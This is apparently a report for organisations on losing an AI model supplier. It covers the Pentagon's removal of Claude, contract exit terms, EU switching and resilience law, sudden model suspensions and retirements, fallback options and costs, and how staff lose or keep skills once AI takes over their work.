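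On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told senior leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, starting with critical systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors also had to certify that they had complied. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work that had no viable alternative. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, quotes a contracts lawyer, Franklin Turner, who expected a flurry of exemption requests.

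Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) brought this second memo to light in July. The department therefore had three successive deadlines:

| Who set it, and when | Time allowed | Deadline | Days from the deadline to 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, 27 February | Six months | 27 August | 39 |
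| Davies, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September | 33 |
| Davies, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September | 6 |

The department finished removing Claude more than a month after the deadline Hegseth had announced publicly, but at most six days after its own last deadline. The official's statement was a reply to a question from the BBC and did not give a stopping date, so the department may have stopped using Claude before it said so.

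Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, 98 days in, although some had heard earlier. Contractors had until 1 August to list every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. Making the list was hard because a contractor may not know that a program it buys from another company relies on Claude.

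### What the department had to replace

A source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The magazine itself thought the hardest part of removing Claude would be rewiring everything built around it.

Much of that was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme from 2017. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google withdrew from the programme in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Analysts use Maven to organise material such as satellite images and drone footage. The BBC's sources said staff fed this data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets and compiling one-page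 briefs for senior officers.

In March, Reuters journalists reported in Military Times that Maven used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of their sources said that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) had carried the same account two weeks earlier. It doesn't distinguish prompts that Claude answers while Maven is running, which somebody has to rewrite and retest for the next model, from programs that Claude Code wrote, which can run indefinitely without Claude. The Air Force laboratory told contractors to remove "all products and services provided by Anthropic", which leaves it unclear whether they also had to remove such programs. Turner said that contractors may also struggle to show that their software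 contains no open-source code from Anthropic.

The replacement also needed approval for classified or military networks. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Counted from Hegseth's order, that period would have ended between February and August 2027. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such networks takes many months.

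Maven seems to have moved much faster than Saunders's estimate. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, the move took no more than about four and a half months. The estimate may not apply, because Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, whereas only the model inside Maven changed. The department may also have shortened the approval process. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the migration as fast-tracked, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, so another organisation can't safely plan on either 12 months or four.

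The department also had to retrain its staff. People who had used Claude for months had learned which prompts worked badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the keenest users to lose the most, because they had built the most elaborate workflows. Some developers had built agents on Claude to sift through large amounts of data, and changing supplier meant losing those agents.

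An official told Reuters that staff were in some cases querying large datasets by hand, with programs such as Microsoft Excel, where they had previously used Claude. Nobody has published how much slower this manual fallback was or how many tasks depended on it.

### Conflicting accounts of when Claude left

| Date | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | A Marine Corps colonel | The Marines will not use Claude in Maven |
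| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90% has moved; Maven moved months ago; the rest will finish by the end of the month |
| Reported 5 October | The BBC's sources | The department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran |
| 5 October | A department official | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |
| 20 November | Emil Michael | The department does not use Claude for "war activities" |

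The colonel's remark comes from Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. MeriTalk received the same October statement as the BBC (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

Michael's account of Maven and that of the BBC's sources could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The sources said that Claude was in use the week before in research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations. They also said that it was embedded in Maven, but the BBC's report gives no date for this. Maven could have moved off Claude while staff still used it in other ways. Different services may also have stopped using Claude in Maven at different times, as the Marines' early decision suggests.

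Neither Michael nor the BBC's sources are neutral. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, so a smooth migration reflects well on him. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have known about only part of the department or an earlier month. Michael's 90% figure is also hard to interpret because he didn't say what he was counting. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10% could include the ones people used most.

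Accounts of the models' quality also differ. In March, one IT contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September, Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. The models may have improved in those six months. At the same conference, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining that the government's GenAI.mil platform did not allow staff to build agents or connect it to an inbox, so the comparison shows little about the replacement models.

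Several points remain unresolved:

- Nobody has published the date on which each service stopped using Claude in Maven.
- It is not known whether Davies granted any exemptions, which could explain some of the late use.
- The October statement doesn't say whether contractors had finished removing Claude from their defence work.
- The department may still use Anthropic's models for some purposes.

The last doubt comes partly from Michael's own words. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts an account of his CNBC interview, he was asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all and ruled out only war activities, supply-chain activities and the things Anthropic refuses to do. Judge Rita Lin also wrote in the California case's *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) that the government was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its newer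 model, Mythos, in sensitive contexts. Those discussions don't show that the Pentagon used Mythos, but the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used it throughout the dispute.

### How far the case applies to other organisations

Kahn described the Pentagon's use of Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting freely. Claude sat on top of existing software and was not connected to anything that could, for example, issue a command to a weapon. Although the department used Claude Code and some agents built by its developers, the reporting mentions no payments to recover and no wrong ledger entries. The case therefore provides evidence mainly about replacing a supplier and retraining people, and little about reversing an agent's actions or cleaning up its access.

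Several of the things that slowed the Pentagon are rare elsewhere, so a firm whose agent does more than Claude did won't necessarily need more than seven months to remove it.

The war was one reason the department went on using Claude for months. Claude's main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and a retired admiral, Mark Montgomery, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day. Few commanders would want to change that software in the middle of a campaign, and Anthropic did not force them to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted to avoid depriving the military of important tools during combat and had discussed a smooth transition.

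Users also had a reason to wait. A chief information officer at one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Some Pentagon staff delayed because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Waiting was reasonable while the courts were considering the ban, and it may be again. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, and a ruling against the government could let Claude back in. Until then, contractors that rely on Anthropic's models in government work face legal risk despite the company's win in California, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk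 Designation Upheld* (2026).

Reliance on one approved supplier is the condition most likely to recur in ordinary organisations. When Hegseth gave his order, the classified networks had no second language model to take over the work, so the department had to get one approved while the deadline was running. Michael himself called relying solely on one model a mistake, with or without a dispute. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, by contrast, said in March that it expected minimal impact because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. The company had an interest in reassuring its customers, and no later report confirms its forecast. An approved second model would have spared the Pentagon at least the wait for approval, but not the work of rewriting Maven's prompts or retraining its analysts.

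## Contract terms, legal rights and sudden loss of a supplier

The Pentagon had about six months to replace Claude, and Anthropic kept it running in the meantime. A private firm may get a month or a few hours. Its contract, the law and the fallback it prepared determine how long it has and what it can take with it.

### Exit terms

| Term | What the invoice firm should ask for | What can go wrong without it |
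|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least the 104 days the firm needs to test and move | The supplier leaves before the replacement works |
| Export | Prompts, memory, logs and settings in formats other software can open | The firm has to rebuild them from scratch |
| Continued service | The same service until the move is finished | 2,667 invoices a month wait |
| Deletion | Deletion after the firm has checked its export, with written confirmation | Vendors' bank details stay on the supplier's servers |
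| Price | The old price throughout notice and transition | The supplier raises the price for a customer who can't leave yet |
| Model retirement | A separate notice period for each model | The contract continues but the model behind the agent changes |
| Loss of an upstream supplier | Prompt warning if the supplier is about to lose a model it rents from someone else | The firm learns of it from the news |

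The export clause needs the most care, because a supplier can hand over everything in a form that is nearly useless. The clerk who traced the 30 duplicate payments needed to match supplier, amount and invoice number. That is possible with a table of tool calls that includes their times, inputs and results, but a PDF of the agent's conversations would mean days of retyping. The supplier should export the agent's memory as dated text notes. The firm should test the export once while it is still on good terms with the supplier.

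Firms in the European Union don't have to write these clauses themselves, because an expert group convened by the European Commission has published standard ones for cloud services. Mondaq describes them as a way to comply with the Data Act, the EU law on access to data and on switching between cloud services. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks many cloud services don't need such detailed clauses, but the detail seems worth having for an agent that releases $6 million a month.

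### The Data Act's switching rules

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Its switching rules cover "data processing services", roughly cloud computing, and they require the contract to give the customer a right to leave. Leaving works as follows:

1. The customer gives notice. The supplier can't demand more than two months.
2. A transition period follows, normally of no more than 30 calendar days. The contract stays in force, and the supplier has to give reasonable help with the move, whether to another provider or to the customer's own computers. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces this text.
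3. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, according to the text of Article 25 that the consultancy DATUREX reproduces.
4. The supplier erases the customer's data.

Deloitte Legal notes that the transition can last up to seven months in exceptional cases, and the customer can also ask for more than 30 days.

If the invoice firm were in Ireland and gave two months' notice on 1 March, the transition would start on 1 May and end by 31 May, and the firm could collect its data until 30 June. It would have 91 days of service, 13 fewer than it needs. It could ask for a longer transition or start testing two weeks before giving notice.

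Under the EU Data Act, a supplier may charge a customer for switching until 12 January 2027, but no more than the switch costs the supplier. From that date the Act generally bans such charges, including fees for extracting data, according to the law firm Kennedys. Leaving can still be expensive, because the Act permits proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Goodwin expects enforcement to focus on terms that discourage customers from switching (*Navigating the EU Data Act*, 2025), so a penalty equal to all the remaining fees might not be allowed. The right to leave also covers contracts signed before September 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

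The contract must list what the customer can take, including at least all "exportable data". The Act defines this as the service's input and output data, along with metadata that the customer's use generates or helps to generate, but excludes the supplier's trade secrets and intellectual property. The prompts the invoice firm's staff wrote and the invoices it sent in are clearly exportable, but the built-in instructions of a ready-made agent probably aren't.

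It is unclear whether the agent's memory counts as exportable data, because the agent wrote the notes rather than the customer. Taylor Wessing summarises exportable data and assets as essentially the content a customer uploaded, which would exclude the notes. The statutory definition is broader, and a note about how a vendor bills the customer looks like data generated by the customer's use of the service. A supplier could object that the memory's format reveals how its product works. Listing memory and logs as exportable in the contract settles the question without a lawsuit.

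### Whether a hosted agent is a data processing service

The definition requires on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow and shrink with little effort from the supplier, and it doesn't mention AI. A model rented through an API, the interface through which programs call it, seems to fit, since the customer is renting time on the supplier's processors. The supplier of a ready-made invoice agent could argue that it sells processed invoices, not computing. But the category also includes some software that customers use over the internet. Goodwin includes "certain" software of this kind, depending on how it works, while DLA Piper thinks most suppliers of such software have to comply. An invoice agent is similar enough to that software that a customer can reasonably claim the right, though the customer shouldn't rely on the claim alone.

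A firm that paid a consultancy extra to build a tailored agent may have weaker rights than one that bought the standard product. DLA Piper lists exceptions for services whose main features are custom-built and not sold on a broad commercial scale, and for services supplied for a limited time for testing.

The European Commission proposed loosening these rules in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Contracts signed up to 12 September 2025 would be exempt from most of the switching duties if the supplier had largely adapted the service to the customer or was a small or mid-sized company. Later contracts and basic computing infrastructure would get no exemption, and the limits on switching charges would remain. The European Parliament and the member states had to approve the proposal, so a firm with an older contract should check the current text of the Act before giving notice.

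All of these rules concern a customer who wants to leave. The two-month limit applies to the notice a supplier can demand, and doesn't require a supplier to give any notice before it withdraws a model.

### What a bank must have ready

Financial firms in the EU must also plan for a supplier's disappearance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers almost every kind of digital service, so a bank doesn't have to settle whether its agent counts as cloud computing. The duty, set out in Article 28, applies if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. An agent that releases payments would usually meet this test, and one that drafts credit assessments, like the agents at DBS, might meet it if lending would stop without it.

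For such a service, the bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients get. It has to plan for the supplier's failure and for a decline in quality, as well as for ending the contract itself. In practice it needs to have ready:

- a documented exit plan that it has tested sufficiently and reviews periodically
- an identified alternative, either another supplier or the bank's own systems
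- a transition plan for moving the service and its data there securely
- contingency measures that keep the business running in the meantime

Article 30 also requires the contract to provide for an adequate transition period, during which the supplier continues the service, and for the return of data in an easily accessible format, even if the supplier becomes insolvent.

The British approach is similar but, unlike the EU text, it separates an orderly exit from a "stressed exit", for instance after a supplier's insolvency. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to plan for both. Its supervisory statement on outsourcing, which took effect in March 2022, doesn't prescribe how a firm should manage a stressed exit. British banks must also set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service. A bank that can tolerate two days without payments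 can't use a 30-day transition as its plan for a stressed exit.

An exit plan for an AI agent goes out of date faster than one for a payroll system, because the alternative in the plan may be withdrawn too.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the more powerful Mythos 5, because officials worried that Fable 5 could help with cyberattacks. According to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*, Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of millions of users, so it turned the model off for everyone. According to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a secondary Russian report, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, dates the model's worldwide return to 1 July. The outage lasted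 18 or 19 days, depending on how one counts.

No exit term in the table would have kept the service running, since a contract can't exempt a supplier from a government order. The published notice periods allow for such cases. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice, or three for specialised variants of a model, but can shorten this if safety or compliance concerns require it. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch on its cloud but reserves the right to retire it sooner in an emergency. These terms help organisations plan ordinary upgrades but offer the least protection when a model is withdrawn for legal or security reasons.

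Buying Fable 5 through a different company would not have helped, because access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft also stopped and returned only gradually. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so a customer who had kept a working set-up on Opus 4.8 could return to it. Most customers had probably not moved important work to a three-day-old model, so the episode was a mild test of suddenly losing a model. Press accounts quote individual developers and don't describe how businesses managed.

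The restored model also behaved differently. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, Anthropic had added a program that blocks risky requests before they reach Fable 5, and warned that it would also block some legitimate coding tasks. BridgeMind, a group that tests models on coding, reported that the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the new filter for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the figures. A firm whose agent depends on a suspended model should therefore repeat its tests on the restored version before giving the agent its work back.

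The price changed as well. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions on 8 July and charge $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that the company postponed this to 12 July after complaints. A contract clause on price would have helped customers.

### Cursor, August to December 2026

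Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. When SpaceX bought it, the change of ownership gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel its contract. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and describes the notice as the maximum the contract provided. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

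The developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor weren't parties to that contract. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed their options as entering their own OpenAI key in Cursor, installing OpenAI's own coding agent inside it, or switching to another company's model. A personal key worked for chat and for agent requests that a person started, but not for background agents or automations, which ran unattended.

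Cursor itself was less exposed. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at about 5%, which Tom's Guide reports as a share of model traffic and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports as a share of customers.

The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build (The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). Customers who did nothing kept their access but went without new models for three months. That doesn't make waiting a good policy, because on 11 November customers couldn't have known that access would be extended the next day, and those who had tested a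 second model in September still had a tested alternative in December.

### GPT-5.5 and its successors

OpenAI set 14 October as the date GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding agent. Jin (2026) reported this on 17 September, 27 days ahead, in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*. The change applied only to people who sign in with a ChatGPT plan. Developers who pay per call through the API could keep using the model, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*.

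So two customers running the same agent on the same model can get very different amounts of notice. OpenAI also gave a month's notice when it removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, told customers to update workspace defaults, saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks before the cut-off. Scheduled tasks are the easiest to forget, because nobody sees the model's name when they run. The quickest remedy for a firm caught by such a deadline is to switch to an API key. It can then keep the old model while it tests a new one, but it pays for that usage separately.

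The recommended replacement for a retired model may soon be retired too. OpenAI suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as one replacement for GPT-5.5, but has since scheduled it to leave the same products on 23 December, 70 days after GPT-5.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes the company as saying it generally retires models that are "two generations back". The invoice firm needs 104 days to change models, so on a ChatGPT plan it would still be testing GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI withdrew it.

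### A second supplier, a model in-house or the clerks

If the invoice firm lost its model for 18 days, as Fable 5's customers did, about 2,400 invoices would arrive in that time. The two clerks could process 800 of them, leaving 1,600 invoices worth $2.4 million waiting.

The comparison below assumes that the agent uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per invoice. For the second supplier, it uses the late-September price of GPT-6.1 Sol, which was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens according to OpenAI's Gujarati release notes, *રિલીઝ નોટ્સ* (2026). The other prices are invented. They are $20 an hour for a rented server, running ten hours a day, and $35 an hour for temporary staff. The times are rough estimates.

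| Fallback | Time to start if prepared | Time to start if not | Extra cost over 18 days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier's model | Hours | Two weeks or more | $144 | One government order could stop both suppliers |
| Open-weight model in-house | A day or two | Several weeks | $3,600 | The firm has to run and secure it |
| The two clerks alone | At once | At once | None | 1,600 invoices wait |
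| The clerks and temporary staff | A few days | Weeks | $14,000 | The temporary staff must already know the job |

The second supplier is by far the cheapest to run, but the $144 excludes the rewriting, testing and approval that any change of model needs. The firm must repeat some of that work whenever either supplier replaces a model. Running the 1,000-invoice test set once costs about $60 in tokens, so most of the expense is people's time. Sending the second supplier a small share of live invoices every month would show whether the connection still works. Without this preparation, a second supplier is of little use in a short outage. Most executives in Zapier's survey expected to switch within four weeks, but Fable 5 was back in under three.

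Unlike the other options, an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn by a supplier once the firm has downloaded it. It can also be good enough, as Verint found when it replaced Claude 3 Haiku with Qwen3-32B. But Haiku was a small and ageing model, and a firm that relies on the strongest available model would probably notice a drop in quality. The firm also needs someone who can keep the server running. That is hard to justify for one outage every few years, but it may be justified for a bank that must show its supervisor a tested alternative.

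Manual work needs neither a supplier's approval nor a model, but it is the slowest fallback to expand. The $14,000 pays for 400 hours from people who already know the ledger, but a firm that dismissed its clerks two years ago may not find such people. The firm can reduce the urgent work by sorting the invoices by due date. If a tenth of the waiting invoices are due within the 18 days, the two clerks can pay those 160 in 40 hours and let the rest wait.

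Each of these fallbacks depends on material the firm must already hold when it loses the supplier. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and workflows that should work without any single provider. Keeping a weekly copy of the invoice agent's prompts, memory and logs in the firm's own storage would cost almost nothing, and there may be no time to make one with only 90 minutes' warning.

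## Giving the work back to people

The invoice firm can fall back on its clerks only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the job.

### How dependence forms

Staff departures are the most visible cause of dependence. When the invoice firm went from six clerks to two, it lost two-thirds of its working hours.

The clerks who stay lose practice. They may spend their days releasing payments and answering suppliers' calls, and process a whole invoice by hand only a few times a month. If each invoice then takes 20 minutes instead of 15, two clerks can process 1,000 a month rather than 1,333.

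Knowledge of exceptions can disappear without anyone noticing. Suppose a clerk who left knew that one supplier sends a monthly statement that looks exactly like an invoice and should never be paid. The agent may have a note about this in its memory, but the remaining clerks may never have heard of it. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Forrester analyst Betsy Summers says companies automating tasks often miss the invisible work people do beyond their job descriptions.

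The workload can also grow until only the agent can handle it. Once invoices are cheap to process, the firm might let its suppliers bill weekly instead of monthly. If the number of invoices rises by 20% a year, the firm will receive 5,760 a month after two years. Processing them by hand would take 1,440 hours, the work of almost nine clerks, so rehiring the four who left would no longer be enough.

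### Lost capacity and lost skill

Lost capacity means that the firm has too few working hours. Lost skill means that its staff work more slowly or make more mistakes than they used to. A manager can tell the two apart by giving a clerk a difficult invoice and plenty of time. If the clerk gets it right, the firm needs more hours, and it can hire temporary staff or pay the most urgent invoices first. If the clerk gets it wrong, more hours won't help much, and the staff need practice, written procedures or help from somebody who remembers how to do the work.

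Many firms will have lost both. If the invoice firm hires four newcomers who need 30 minutes per invoice, it again has six clerks working a total of 1,000 hours a month, but they can process only 2,667 invoices in the first month. The remaining 1,333 have to wait until the newcomers have learned the job.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. Klarna (2024) announced that in its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's service chats, and did the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff.

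In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that those 700 people worked for outside customer service providers, and that the company now needed a little more than 2,000 such workers instead of 3,000. Klarna had cut about 800 of its own jobs in 2022, but he attributed this to a change in investor sentiment and said that none of those people worked in customer service. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, reports that Klarna laid off service staff, which conflicts with his account.

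In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Kate Leggett of Forrester said that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't deal with complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch. Both accounts may be right, because most questions are simple and a good average can hide poor answers to the hard ones.

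Klarna then promised that customers could always reach a person. It also began a pilot, with two people at the time, in which freelancers answered customers from home on schedules they chose. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna hoped the freelancers would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced staff, so the change was partly from one group of human workers to another. Klarna still did not replace its own employees when they left.

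Klarna kept the assistant and used it for more work. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations still rose by 20%, from $44 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $53 million a year later, according to its results. The number of active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell. Klarna also reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022.

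Klarna is a weak example of a company bringing its staff back, although people often cite it as one. It could quickly offer customers a person again because a large outsourced workforce had never stopped answering them.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of them would be replaced by a voice bot meant to handle simple queries on the bank's enquiries line.

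The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. That alone hardly justifies 45 redundancies, because if those employees worked 37.5 hours a week, each avoided call would have had to save about 50 minutes of work. The bank may have expected the reduction to grow.

Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment had been wrong and the 45 roles "were not redundant". It apologised and let the employees choose between staying, moving to another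 job in the bank and leaving with a payment.

The union has an interest in how people tell this story, but the bank's admission supports its main point. The fault lay in the forecast of demand, and by the union's account, management had not planned for the increase in calls to last several months. The bank did not say that the bot had given bad answers, and it cancelled the redundancies without announcing any change to the bot.

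This was the easiest of the three reversals because it took about a month and the 45 people were still in their jobs and in practice. A firm can leave itself the same option by keeping its staff until the agent has been through a busy season, which for the invoice firm means at least one year-end.

### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford had increasingly relied on automated systems to find defects. In October 2025 it told investors it had installed 900 AI-powered cameras in its plants, according to Hindustan Times' *$55 billion company rehires engineers after AI fails*. In June 2026 its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the automated systems had not produced the desired results. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

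Many headlines said that Ford had rehired 350 engineers whom AI had replaced. According to the company statement reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Dar's *Ford rehired veteran engineers after AI fell short on quality* cites a Bloomberg report that Ford added the specialists over three years and that many had worked there before. Neither article gives the number of former employees or shows that Ford had dismissed them because of AI.

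The engineers look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory floor, run mandatory meetings about quality problems and teach younger colleagues. They have also reprogrammed the AI tools. Ford kept its automated checks and added to them. *ИИ-бумеранг*, a roundup in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports 100,000 new automated tests, and a Ford spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI had been an important part of the gains in quality.

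It is hard to know what caused those gains. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that the engineers were contributing to savings of hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. But Ford had also put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader in 2023. AI was also not the only cause of the original trouble. Ford's warranty bill was already $4.8 billion in 2023, according to Vedomosti, and Poon said that for years the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

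Ford mainly lacked knowledge, so a few hundred people could make a difference at such a large company. The invoice firm might similarly gain more from one former clerk who knows the exceptions than from three newcomers, particularly if that clerk also corrects the agent's instructions.

### How well people work without AI after using it

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on screen. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The study compares the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months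 after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancer.

| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

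The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors more tired or hurried. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI arrived, although AI usually raises detection in trials. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the doctors did get worse, the study can't show whether they lost an ability or paid less attention on days without AI. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability.

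The results justify checking for lost skill, but not predicting a fall of similar size among accounts clerks.

People may also never learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete a task with a programming library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group had not worked significantly faster. The experiment was short and did not test whether people lose skills they already have. It is most relevant to a clerk whom the invoice firm hires after the agent arrives, who has no earlier practice to fall back on. The researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had little to gain from this result.

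Some workers would rather not work without AI. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, runs experiments that randomly assign whether developers may use AI on a task. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had kept some tasks out of the experiments because they did not want to do them without AI, even though it paid them $50 an hour. This shows reluctance rather than inability, but reluctance still matters to a manager who has to ask staff to do the work by hand.

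Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 cut off access suddenly. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the GitHub output of more than 8,000 developers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions during this period, so output may have recovered because people regained access to AI rather than because they learned to work without it. The models of 2023 did far less of a developer's work than those of 2026, so a ban today could cause a longer disruption.

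### Choosing what to practise

Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

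If office work is similar, the invoice firm's clerks need little practice at typing in invoice details. They should concentrate on decisions that are rare, costly to get wrong and normally left to the agent:

- confirming a change of bank details by telephoning the supplier
- recognising a duplicate under a different invoice number
- applying a credit note to the right invoice
- deciding what to do with an invoice that has no purchase order
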